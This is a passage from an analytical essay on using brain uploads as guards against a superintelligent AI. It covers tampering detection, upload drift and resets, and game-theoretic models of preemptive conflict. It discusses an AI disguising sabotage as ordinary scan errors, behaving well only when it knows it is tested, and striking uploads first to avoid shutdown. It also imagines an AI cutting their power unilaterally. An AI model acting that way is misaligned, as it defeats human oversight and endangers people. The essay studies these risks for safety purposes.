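One check is to compare the upload with the person it came from. If the original is still alive, testers can give both the same problems and ask both about shared memories. If the scan destroys the brain, testers have to rely on tests from before the scan and on people who knew the original well. Linssen and Koene suggest a wide range of tests, including mazes, memory tasks, personal recollections and measures of social behaviour, but they consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that becoming an upload could itself change someone's desires and goals, so they suggest running the first tests straight afterwards, before such changes build up.

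Tests of this kind would catch a clumsy emulation, but probably not careful sabotage. If an upload behaved differently in only one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a situation. Testing can't easily establish that the uploads fail independently of the AI, either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability is extremely high. To be 95 per cent confident that two systems fail together less than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million trials without a joint failure, and nobody could stage that many realistic attempts to take over a country.

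Independent scans might reveal tampering that tests missed. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a similar defence against Thompson's attack. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same code again, and compare the final program with the suspect one. If the process is exactly repeatable, any difference is evidence of sabotage or error. Two teams could likewise build uploads from the same brain with different microscopes and software, then compare the results.

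The comparison would be much less exact for brains, however. Two untampered scans would differ in many small ways, and two untampered uploads would soon behave differently because brains are probably chaotic. The teams could only judge whether the differences looked like ordinary errors, and an AI that knew how they judged this could disguise its changes as ordinary errors. A scan that destroyed the tissue would also leave the second team nothing to scan, unless the method preserved the slices. And if both teams relied on the same wrong theory of how neurons learn, their uploads might agree and both be wrong, as Knight and Leveson's students sometimes were.

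Scans made before the AI existed would at least be free of its influence, if people had stored them where it could not alter them. Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, but for a different reason, and they consider this the weaker of their predictions. Running an old scan would still require trustworthy software.

That software could be fairly simple. A program that applies the same few equations to every neuron might be short enough for a small group to read in full. They could run it on computers made before the AI. Those computers would be too slow or too few to run a whole team of guards, but they might run one upload slowly. Engineers could then ask the slow upload and the fast ones the same questions. A marked difference in character would suggest that something was wrong with the newer chips or software. However,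 these checks would miss sabotage in the scan data, which contains almost everything that makes the upload a particular person, because the old computer would use the same data.

Machine-checked proofs, in which a small checking program confirms every logical step, could make the software more trustworthy. People could let the AI write the proof, because they would need to trust only the checker, the computer it ran on and the exact statement being proved. Engineers might prove that the emulator follows its equations, or that no message can reach the uploads without leaving a record. But a proof compares a program with a written specification, and nobody has yet written one for a person's loyalty. A proof also can't show that the specification describes the right thing. Some of the AI-written programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed because the specification was unclear about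 how to measure an angle.

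## Would the uploads themselves stay trustworthy?

Even a flawless copy of a decent person would have abilities no human has ever had. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that nobody could safely trust a human with them.

Dearnaley argues that having human values does not make a person aligned with humanity. Stalin had human desires, and his subjects suffered because he acted on them. If people were naturally aligned with one another, they would not need locks or police. Love, in the sense of wanting what is good for someone else as much as for oneself, is rare, and even very good parents are not completely selfless. Dearnaley thinks a fully aligned agent, which would want to survive only so that it could go on helping, would be closer to an angel than to a good person by human standards.

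The law can restrain ordinary people partly because no criminal is vastly faster and cleverer than everyone else. Uploads that could upgrade themselves might gain that advantage, and they would threaten one another as well as biological humans. An upload with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against one with an IQ of 10,000 and Stalin's morals. Dearnaley proposes a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. He therefore thinks aligned AI is the only solution to the uploading problem, and that people who hope uploading will solve the alignment problem have it backwards. Giving an upload an angel's morals would be even harder than giving them to an AI, since someone would also have to persuade every upload to accept the change.

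This is a problem for the hedge because, if an aligned AI has to police the uploads, they lose that oversight when the AI fails, which is also when they would be using the most power. And an AI strong enough to restrain them while it was aligned could probably disable them once it wasn't. But Dearnaley is writing about uploads that improve themselves and move freely through society. An upload serving as a guard would need much less policing if it couldn't copy or upgrade itself and could only veto a few kinds of decision.

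### How good does a guard have to be?

Dearnaley grants that most people, apart from the few per cent who are sociopaths or psychopaths, have a working conscience and a sense of fairness. He considers them less misaligned than a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that would turn the world into paperclips. People also have long practice dealing with greed, vanity and ambition, which is why companies have auditors and presidents have term limits.

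The hedge needs uploads that care whether humanity survives. That is a much lower standard than sainthood, and a lazy or vain person could meet it. The researcher Cole Wyeth defends a similar standard in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Wyeth's "weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical upload would care at least a little about the person it came from. Even if it became all-powerful, it would want that person to survive and would try to make their life better. Wyeth is confident of this claim but offers little argument for it. The claim also covers only one person, while the hedge needs uploads that care about eight billion strangers.

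A reader objected that some people care about nobody, and described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on others. Wyeth answered that people should upload more than ten individuals, so that if a few turned out to be evil, the rest could band together and enforce norms as people do now. This works only if the uploads come from different people. If 3 per cent of candidates are dangerous and screening catches none, a force of 10,000 different people will have about 300 dangerous members and 9,700 who might stop them, whereas 10,000 copies of one candidate have a 3 per cent chance of all being dangerous.

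One of Dearnaley's readers suggested editing an upload to make it more aligned. Neuroscientists know a good deal about brains, and experimenters with full access to an emulation might have more success aligning it than they would with an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader called the idea dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. However, editing would weaken one of the main reasons for choosing an upload, because nobody would have decades of experience with the edited person.

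### Does power corrupt people?

People who reach high office usually wanted it, so their record can't show whether power changed them or corrupt people are more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 Swiss business students became leaders, and each decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers, who had no say.

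A leader with one follower could keep a default split of 220 points to 190, or give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20. The leader could also take 50 more points, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that let them take 150 points at a cost to the followers of 180. The researchers estimated how likely a leader was to choose an option that harmed the group:

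| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Part of the doubling from 39 to 78 per cent may come from the design. A leader choosing at random would pick a harmful option a third of the time when given three options and half the time when given four. The loss was also split among more followers, so each lost less, and some leaders may have felt that they were hurting nobody very much.

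The second experiment is more relevant to choosing a guard. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made decisions over 15 rounds. Of these, 72 gained two more followers after five rounds and access to the most selfish option after ten. Among leaders who had endorsed a fair choice at the start, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

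Students who had scored high on honesty in a personality test weeks earlier behaved better at the start, but power increased their selfish choices about as much as everyone else's. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. If this holds more generally, choosing honest people and testing them in ordinary life would not be enough. Testers would also have to observe how candidates behaved for some time after gaining power.

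These games were very different from guarding a superintelligence. The leaders were anonymous, were about 21 years old, and earned an average of $59. Nobody could punish them, and they had no duty to anyone beyond the game. More than half of the leaders with little power also broke their own rule, so selfishness didn't require much power. Mead (2018), following up the work on testosterone, notes that not everyone misuses power.

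Other experiments had mixed results. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results and found no significant overall effect of temporary power on how helpful or generous people were. Power made people about 0.75 standard deviations more generous when others could see what they did. It seemed to make them 0.37 standard deviations less generous when nobody could see, though the margin of error just includes zero. Only 23 of the results specified whether others could see. In some rows of the published data, the effect and its margin of error have opposite signs, so the exact figures deserve caution.

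*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that people in powerful roles were more willing than people with high status to prevent harm or help others at a cost to their reputation. A guard might have to do that by raising an alarm about a popular AI. In another of the paper's studies, people who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game like the one Bendahan and colleagues used. Grigorios Lamprinakos and others found that power can either increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts it strengthens, and advise finding out what people think about behaving ethically before giving them power.

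So the experiments give some reason to make the uploads' conduct visible to outsiders, though they don't show that power corrupts everyone. But good behaviour by uploads who know they are being watched is weak evidence of how they would behave unwatched. Developers have the same problem when an AI recognises that it is being tested.

History gives more reason to worry about power that nobody can take back. Dearnaley thinks that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well, and that they almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to step down safely. He offers no count, and some did step down, including the Roman dictator Sulla and the emperor Diocletian. He also allows that people who become autocrats may be a biased sample. Uploads chosen for the job might do better, unless most volunteers want power.

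Dearnaley doubts that uploads would be content with luxuries that cost almost nothing, such as a virtual palace, because people also want security, admiration and the ability to make others behave as they think right. He has wondered whether the world would be better off with a kind of witness protection for dictators who were ready to retire. This might be easier to offer to uploads because, as Hanson points out, running a retired upload slowly would be very cheap. But an upload that had made enemies by shutting down an AI would have to trust those enemies to keep its computer on.

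### Would a human takeover be better than an AI takeover?

How much risk people should accept from the uploads depends on how bad an upload takeover would be. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) challenges the common assumption that almost any human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI.

Davidson thinks the average future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than the average person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still gain from them. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI far more closely than parents watch a child. But the average AI would not be the one seizing power, so we should compare how good an AI and a person would be if they were the kind that takes over.

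This could reverse the comparison. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher scores are better, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, while people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the AI systems that do so average about 14 and the people about 26. In this example, AI systems have better values on average, but those that seize power are worse than the people who do because AI values vary much more.

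Davidson thinks the cut-off works somewhat differently, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but the AI might still want a good future. A human who took over would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. A human would also make stupid and damaging mistakes more often, unless they took an AI's advice. In the human's favour, many cruel people act that way to get something, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to.

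Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But he cautions that future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward speed and efficiency, with only a little training in kindness. Such an AI might fill the future with efficient work that nobody values.

Davidson first published the argument as *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers disputed much of it. One replied that trained networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, and that those goals may make no sense to humans. The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead.

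Another reader answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler had to protect some people because he needed their help. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first reader replied that rulers want love or fear from other people, and that a terrible world with people in it can still improve, whereas extinction is final. The second reader expected AI companions to satisfy such a ruler just as well.

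Another reader argued that Stalin would be better than a paperclip maximiser because humans sleep, need affection, have one vulnerable body and eventually die, and their children may turn out kinder. Most of these limits would not apply to an upload, which could work in shifts with its copies, keep backups and run for as long as it had hardware. Many dictatorships have ended or softened when the dictator died, but a cruel upload that took power might hold it for much longer than a human could.

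The dispute about extinction still gives the hedge some support. Uploads would remember having parents and friends, some of whom might still be alive. Those ties make uploads less likely than an AI with alien goals to kill everyone, but they offer little protection against tyranny.

### How far could an upload drift?

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 27 years, most of a career, in ten calendar days. After a year it would be a thousand years older, and no human has lived much past 120.

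Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. Within a few subjective centuries, an upload could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, three subjective centuries take less than four months. A guard that had spent those centuries watching one version of the AI might be slow to understand the next.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagrees, arguing that Hanson gives no mechanism for this kind of decay and that old software often becomes more flexible. Parts of the Java programming language, for example, date from 1998 or earlier and have improved with repeated updates. But programmers made those improvements from outside, and Lemire accepts that complex software seems intuitively harder to modify. Nobody knows whether a thousand-year-old mind would decay or become more flexible.

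Uploads might also become better guards as they age. Hanson expects older uploads to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more conscientious. But he also expects them to be more trusting and agreeable, which could be a weakness if their job is to suspect a very persuasive AI.

Even a small risk of betrayal adds up quickly if uploads run at high speed. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan made this point about Hanson's hope that uploads would leave biological humans alone because both relied on the same laws and banks. If each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, Caplan argued, the chance would reach about 40 per cent over 100 generations, which could pass in one calendar year. Hanson replied that he had never meant to be so reassuring, and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Scientific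 American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic, and predicts that very smart uploads will find a way to take all of biological humans' income.

An upload's values might also fail suddenly. AI systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and people can design inputs to fool them. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems, and worries that even an aligned AI could corrupt them unintentionally. A fast upload would be in a very unfamiliar situation. If someone outside took five seconds to answer a question, the upload would experience a wait of nearly an hour and a half. It might spend subjective years with no company except other uploads, many of them copies of itself. Wyeth agrees that someone could break an upload's loyalty by running it 10,000 times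 faster than everything around it until it went insane, but thinks any competent plan would avoid this.

Wyeth also expects slower changes. Without deliberate countermeasures, an upload would tend to drift away from its original, and would have to keep studying that person to go on understanding what they wanted. An upload that began as the original's devoted agent might end up caring about them only a little, or not at all.

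In the discussion that followed, one reader said that their own values had changed over ten years, so a much faster copy would soon disagree with them. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and described feeling protective towards a self of 10 or 15 years ago. The reader thought this was mostly circular, because people judge their new values by those same values. The reader could also imagine being horrified by a version of themselves from centuries ahead, and pointed out that most four-year-olds would spend an adult's money on sweets and toys, but Wyeth thought that minds were much more stable once they had matured.

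An upload that says it has grown wiser after a subjective century would probably say the same if it had become indifferent to humans. But operators could test it in a way they can't test ordinary people, by waking a copy saved at the start of that century and asking it to interview the older one. If the younger copy was horrified, that would be a strong warning, though the younger copy might also misjudge a real improvement because it lacks the experience that led to it.

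In the same discussion, Dai thought that uploading carefully selected people might be acceptable, though "a lot scarier" than his own preferred plan. He feared that power would corrupt them, or that reflection might lead to selfish values. He would first want a pause of several decades to develop the necessary ideas.

### Test, run briefly, reset

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to stop uploads from drifting at all. The paper is about a future economy of uploads, and a *superorganism* in it is a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Applied to guards, the method has four steps:

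1. Operators save the state of a promising upload. Every copy made from that file starts with the same motives and loyalties.
2. They give copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly. A copy made later from the saved file won't remember any of this.
3. If the results are good, they make as many copies as they need and put them to work.
4. After a short time, they delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one from the same file.

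If operators reset guards every hour, a guard running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about six weeks before returning to the state that operators had tested. Without resets, the same guard would experience 27 years in ten days.

Shulman gives reasons some people would agree to this. Someone who believes psychological similarity is what matters might regard deletion and replacement as no worse than waking up after a wild night with no memory of it. Others might accept deletion the way a soldier accepts the risk of dying for their country. Shulman also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

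A guard who did not agree to the work would be dangerous. Wyeth suggests that an upload forced to work constantly without reward might scheme against its original. With 10,000 guards and hourly resets, operators would delete about 88 million copies a year, and if each copy is a person with a right to go on living, the hedge would be an atrocity. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being treated as slaves and wants them to have human rights, with the copies of one person sharing one vote.

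Staged tests may also keep uploads loyal only while they suspect they are being tested. Hanson expects uploads to accept that they will sometimes be in simulations they can't tell from reality, and he expects this to make them especially loyal whenever something unusual happens. But an upload acting as a guard may behave differently once it is sure there is no test, and an AI that wanted its help might try to convince it of that.

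In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suggests that because evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teams, making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. It is also not obvious that anyone could separate values from the rest of a large mind and hold them fixed while everything else adapted. Hanson adds that people who share values can still coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights achieve many of the same gains.

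### What resets cost

A guard that resets every hour forgets whatever it learned about the AI. If it spots a new kind of false log entry at ten o'clock, its replacement at eleven won't recognise it. Hanson similarly says that using copies that last a day or less for ordinary work would save money but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. He adds that there may be no way to merge what copies learn into one mind once they have adapted to different tasks.

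The AI could test arguments on an upload without stealing a copy, because the same person would come on duty every hour with no memory of the last attempt, while the AI would remember everything. Written notes would help, and guards could flag an argument that had nearly worked. But after a few years the notes would take longer to read than the hour each guard had, and an AI that could alter them could control what each new guard believed.

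Operators could update the saved file instead. Shulman mentions new snapshots for jobs that take a long time to learn, and this could also work for guards. Once a year, one copy might study the AI's latest behaviour for six subjective months, which takes less than five hours at 1,000 times speed. Operators would test it again and save it as the new starting point. After forty years the guards would be twenty subjective years older than the first ones, instead of 40,000. Many people change at least as much over a career as the guards would in those twenty years, and this is probably a reasonable compromise. But the guards would be well behind an AI that learned something new every day, and each update would be another opportunity to tamper with them.

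A more serious problem, which Shulman acknowledges, is that these guards would make excellent soldiers for a dictator. Operators could copy saved states billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all held identical views, perhaps with one copy watching each resident. They could use such a force to ban weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Shulman also thinks its members might accept losses in war that would deter anyone else, though he suggests joint inspection teams from rival lineages could enforce treaties between them.

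Copies would also be much less likely than ordinary soldiers to stop a coup by refusing to take part. If each of 1,000 soldiers had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order and raising the alarm, at least one almost certainly would. If they were all fresh copies of the same person facing the same order, the chance of any of them doing so would be close to 1 per cent. Hanson likewise expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among uploads, partly because rulers could put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust.

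Resets would make this worse. A human soldier who has doubts may talk to others and later refuse to fire, but a reset would erase an upload's doubts before they could spread. Shulman hopes that people can shape the first uploads to be benevolent through careful selection and testing. But the same tests could find a person who would always obey one general, and resets would then preserve that loyalty for as long as the general, or anyone who stole the file, wanted to use it.

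## Would powerful uploads make conflict more likely?

Uploads that could shut down an AI after it went wrong could also shut it down before it had done anything, because both would require the same access to chips, power stations and networks. The AI would know this and might act against them first, so even completely loyal uploads could make conflict more likely.

No author works out how a superintelligence would respond to a team of uploads guarding it. The closest theory is about war between states, and applying it to uploads and AI is an inference.

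### How might the AI respond?

Suppose the AI is aligned and accepts the uploads as a check on it because people want one. It opens its logs to the uploads and lets them test it. It has no reason to attack them, but its good behaviour can't prove that to them. Even if they knew its present goals perfectly, they couldn't be sure those goals would last. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that leaders who are content today cannot bind themselves or their successors to stay content. The same problem applies to an AI, because retraining could in effect replace it with a successor that has different goals.

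An aligned AI might instead judge the uploads a danger to people, and it might be right, since uploads could want power for themselves. Suppose it discovers that one lineage has been hiding spare copies. It could tell the government and leave the decision to people. But if it thought a coup was minutes away, it might cut off the uploads' electricity and explain later. Jervis recounts that the Austrian statesman Metternich thought the mistakes of the small Italian states could disturb their neighbours, so the great powers had a duty to supervise them. An AI could sincerely believe it had the same duty towards uploads.

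An AI that had drifted would probably disable the uploads before it did anything else. It would be hostile with or without them, but they might force it to attack early, when it could otherwise have waited until it owned its own power stations. A failed early attack could help people, since Sandberg wanted dangerous AI to reveal itself while it was still manageable. A successful one would leave people without their hedge and facing a takeover sooner.

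For the first minute, the uploads couldn't tell whether an aligned AI was stopping a suspected coup or a drifted AI was starting one. At 1,000 times human speed, that minute would feel like almost 17 hours to them. They would have plenty of time to frighten one another and decide to strike back, but would get almost no new evidence from outside.

### The fear of being attacked first

A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other might shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational opponents fought a war neither wanted. The essay is also a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980).

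In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being surprised is worth −0.5, and a war in which both attack is worth 0. Each side also has some probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through madness or a mistake. Its opponent therefore compares

holding back: (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5)

attacking: (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0

Attacking is better only if P is more than 0.5, so both sides stay at peace below that level and both attack above it. Fear does not build up gradually in this model. One unreliable side is enough to cause a war. For example, if one side's P is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the more reliable side attacks in self-defence, and the less reliable side, expecting this, attacks too.

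Schelling did find a gradual build-up in a different model, where each side keeps adjusting its warning system in response to the other's. But according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the war theorist Robert Powell later argued that rational opponents would not be caught in such a spiral.

Uploads would attack the AI if they thought the chance of it turning on them was above 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and −h is the value of suffering one. If that threshold were 50 per cent, uploads who put the chance at 5 per cent would hold back. But they might think that shutting down the AI without a fight would be almost as good as peace, since people could rebuild it. If they put h at 0.95, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the same suspicion would bring them to the point of attacking.

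Jervis explains how such suspicion can arise between sides that both want only to be safe. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also seize German trade and colonies. Uploads would face the same difficulty if they held codes that could switch off every data centre, because the codes would be a constant threat to the AI even if the uploads meant them only as a precaution.

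The security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and both sides are easy to destroy. Jervis contrasts Britain, which could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and had to react early. A team of uploads in a single data centre would be more like Austria, since cutting one cable might disable it. If the uploads were hard to destroy, they could wait to see what the AI was doing before they reacted.

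Conflict is also less likely if others can tell defensive equipment from offensive equipment. A locked generator would protect the uploads without threatening the AI, though the AI would still worry about their power to shut it down. But *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, everyone builds defences, so building them reveals little about anyone's motives.

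A large enough advantage from striking first could rule out peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. They can't build trust by repeatedly playing fair either, because being cheated once is fatal. But Fearon doubts this often causes wars by itself. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but even they did not conclude that peace was impossible, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

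### Fighting before the balance shifts

War is destructive, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that gives each what it would expect to win by fighting, without the losses. Fearon therefore argues that fear alone does not explain war, and that a good explanation has to show what stops the two sides from settling. Each may be hiding its strength, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep the bargain, a problem that matters most when one side is quickly getting stronger.

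Suppose the uploads and the AI disagree over who should control the world's computer chips, which are worth 100 to each side. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning. If they wait until the AI's next upgrade, the uploads' chance falls to one in ten. Fighting at either time reduces each side's payoff by 15.

- If they fight today, each side can expect 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35.
- After the upgrade, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 from fighting, so it would refuse any bargain that gave it less. The uploads could therefore get at most 25.

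The uploads prefer to fight today, because 35 is more than 25. Yet both sides lose by fighting, since an even split would have given each of them 50. The AI would gladly promise to honour an even split after its upgrade, but it would then do better by breaking its promise, and no court or police force could stop it. Even with no attack to fear, the uploads would fight because, as Fearon says of declining states in general, they fear the peace they will have to accept later.

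To put this more generally, let V be the value of the stake, p and q the uploads' chances of winning now and later, and c_U and c_A the costs of fighting to the uploads and the AI. The uploads prefer to fight now if

pV − c_U > qV + c_A, or (p − q)V > c_U + c_A

For bargaining to fail, the shift in power, measured in terms of the stake, has to exceed the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the example, the shift is 40 and the losses add up to 30. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general version, in which bargaining fails if the shift from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would together gain by not fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

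The example assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their average result, and treat a victory as final. It also assumes that they divide the chips only after the upgrade and that nobody can enforce a promise. The answer can also depend on how the costs work. If fighting destroyed 30 per cent of the chips instead of costing each side 15, the uploads could still expect 35 from fighting today. But the AI could expect only 63 from fighting later. That would leave up to 37 for the uploads, so they might prefer to wait.

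A slower shift also makes peace easier. Suppose a fifth of the chips' value, or 20, comes from work they do before the upgrade. The AI could let the uploads have all of that. After the upgrade, the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 − 15 = 57 from fighting over the remaining 80, so the uploads could get up to 23 more. Their total of up to 43 would be better than the 35 they could expect from fighting. With a sudden upgrade, the AI wouldn't have time to compensate them.

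The AI might have the stronger motive to attack if the uploads were gaining power. Suppose it would win 95 per cent of the time before engineers launched the first team of uploads and 50 per cent afterwards. That 45-point drop would again exceed the combined losses of 30 from fighting, so a drifted AI would want to strike between the announcement and the launch. An aligned AI that accepted the uploads as a check on its power wouldn't regard the launch as a loss, so it would have no reason to attack.

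Uploads could also make conflict more likely if an AI underestimated their strength. According to Fearon, Japan knew before its 1904 war with Russia that its army was better than the Russians believed. Saying so would not have convinced Russia, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoiled its plan. Uploads trying to deter an AI would have a similar problem. To prove that they could cut off its electricity, they might have to reveal which cable they would cut, and the AI could then protect it.

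But better information can also lead to war. Powell notes that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If a new inspection method showed the uploads that their AI had drifted, they could go to war with it for the same reason, though in that case people might well want them to.

### What if the guards don't mind dying?

Deterrence works on people partly because they don't want to die. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of ordinary self-interested individuals and the other of uploads that accept deletion as part of their work. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers.

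If an attack would kill nine-tenths of the attackers, self-interested individuals would have a very good reason not to take part, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For the uploads, losing nine-tenths of their copies would be no worse than an ordinary day of deletion and replacement. They could build new hardware with what they captured and soon return to full strength.

In the bargaining example, this attitude would lower the uploads' cost of fighting. If that cost fell from 15 to 1, the two sides' combined cost would fall from 30 to 16, and the uploads would prefer war whenever they expected their chance of winning to drop by more than 16 percentage points. The AI could presumably restore itself from copies too. If its cost also fell to 1, an expected drop of more than 2 points would be enough, and biological people, who have no copies, would bear most of the suffering.

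The risk of conflict therefore depends heavily on the uploads' aims. Shulman's uploads don't mind losing copies because their shared aims survive. If they cared deeply about biological people, they would see every human death as a reason not to fight, and might be more cautious than ordinary soldiers. Uploads that cared only about defeating the AI would be very hard to deter. An opponent would have to threaten their stored files or their ability to rebuild, which would give it a reason to attack those first.

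### Rival states and their uploads

A country that created uploads to guard against its own AI failing or drifting would also have thousands of fast minds that could plan wars or break into foreign computers. Its neighbours would find it hard to tell whether the uploads were meant for defence or attack. Even a neighbour that believed they were only a safeguard might worry about what the next government would do with them.

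*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before any state has superintelligence. It argues that hidden information, and especially the difficulty of making binding agreements, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Uploads could create the same risk. If one state were about to launch a large team of uploads, its rival might attack the data centre while it still could, and then launch its own team.

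*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using a threat of this kind to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Since each state knows this, none should dare to race ahead. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

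*Superintelligence Strategy* and the upload hedge both depend on being able to disable an AI. In the paper's proposal, states would threaten one another's projects before anyone had built a superintelligence, whereas the uploads would threaten one that already existed and might be running hospitals. A government that abandons an AI project can still govern its country, but a drifted AI facing permanent shutdown might have nothing left to lose, so the threat could provoke it instead of restraining it. The two proposals could also conflict, because a rival state might see a large upload programme as a bid for dominance and attack uploads that were built to keep an AI safe.

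Shulman suggests a way for mistrustful states to inspect one another. Each would contribute copies of its uploads to a joint team, which would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. All the members would see the same evidence, and any of them could alert the world to cheating. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regularly resetting the members to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. States might then admit inspectors they would otherwise refuse. But they would have to set this up before they came to fear one another's uploads too much, and all of them would need to trust the computers running the team.

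### Biological humans between the two

A peaceful settlement between the uploads and the AI could still be terrible for everyone else. In the bargaining example, the two sides avoid a war by dividing the stake between themselves, with no share reserved for the eight billion biological people. The uploads would have to insist on a share for humanity, and they might accept a smaller one to avoid the risk of fighting.

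War would be no better for people who couldn't influence it. Suppose a fight would do 15 units of harm to the uploads, 15 to the AI, and 60 to cities and farms. The total harm would be 90, but if neither side cared about the cities and farms, they would decide as though it were 30.

Biological people would also have reason to fear the uploads meant to protect them. A government might be able to switch the uploads off easily in their first year but only with great difficulty in their tenth, after they had taken charge of power stations and trained officials to obey them. Like the declining side in Fearon's theory, the government would be tempted to act early, while it still could. If the uploads expected this, they might hide copies of themselves abroad to survive, before they had any wish to rule. The government would then discover the copies and take them as proof of a plot.

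People could reduce this fear by giving the uploads little power and making it easy to take back, but that would also help a hostile AI. The AI could persuade a nervous government to shut the uploads down instead of attacking them itself.

### When more guards make people less safe

Uploads could make disaster more likely even if nobody starts a war over them. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra security forces could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes three ways Sagan thought this could happen and tests them in a computer simulation.

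Adding a safeguard can bring down the whole system. A second aircraft engine is useful if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, a guard could secretly work for terrorists, and uploading several different people makes it more likely that the guards include a traitor. If each lineage has a 3 per cent chance of being disloyal, ten lineages have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one that is. That risk is acceptable if the other nine can stop the disloyal one, but not if any one lineage can use the shutdown codes alone.

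People also work less carefully when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Each of 10,000 uploads might assume that another had read a worrying log entry. Human inspectors might stop checking altogether because much faster minds were already watching.

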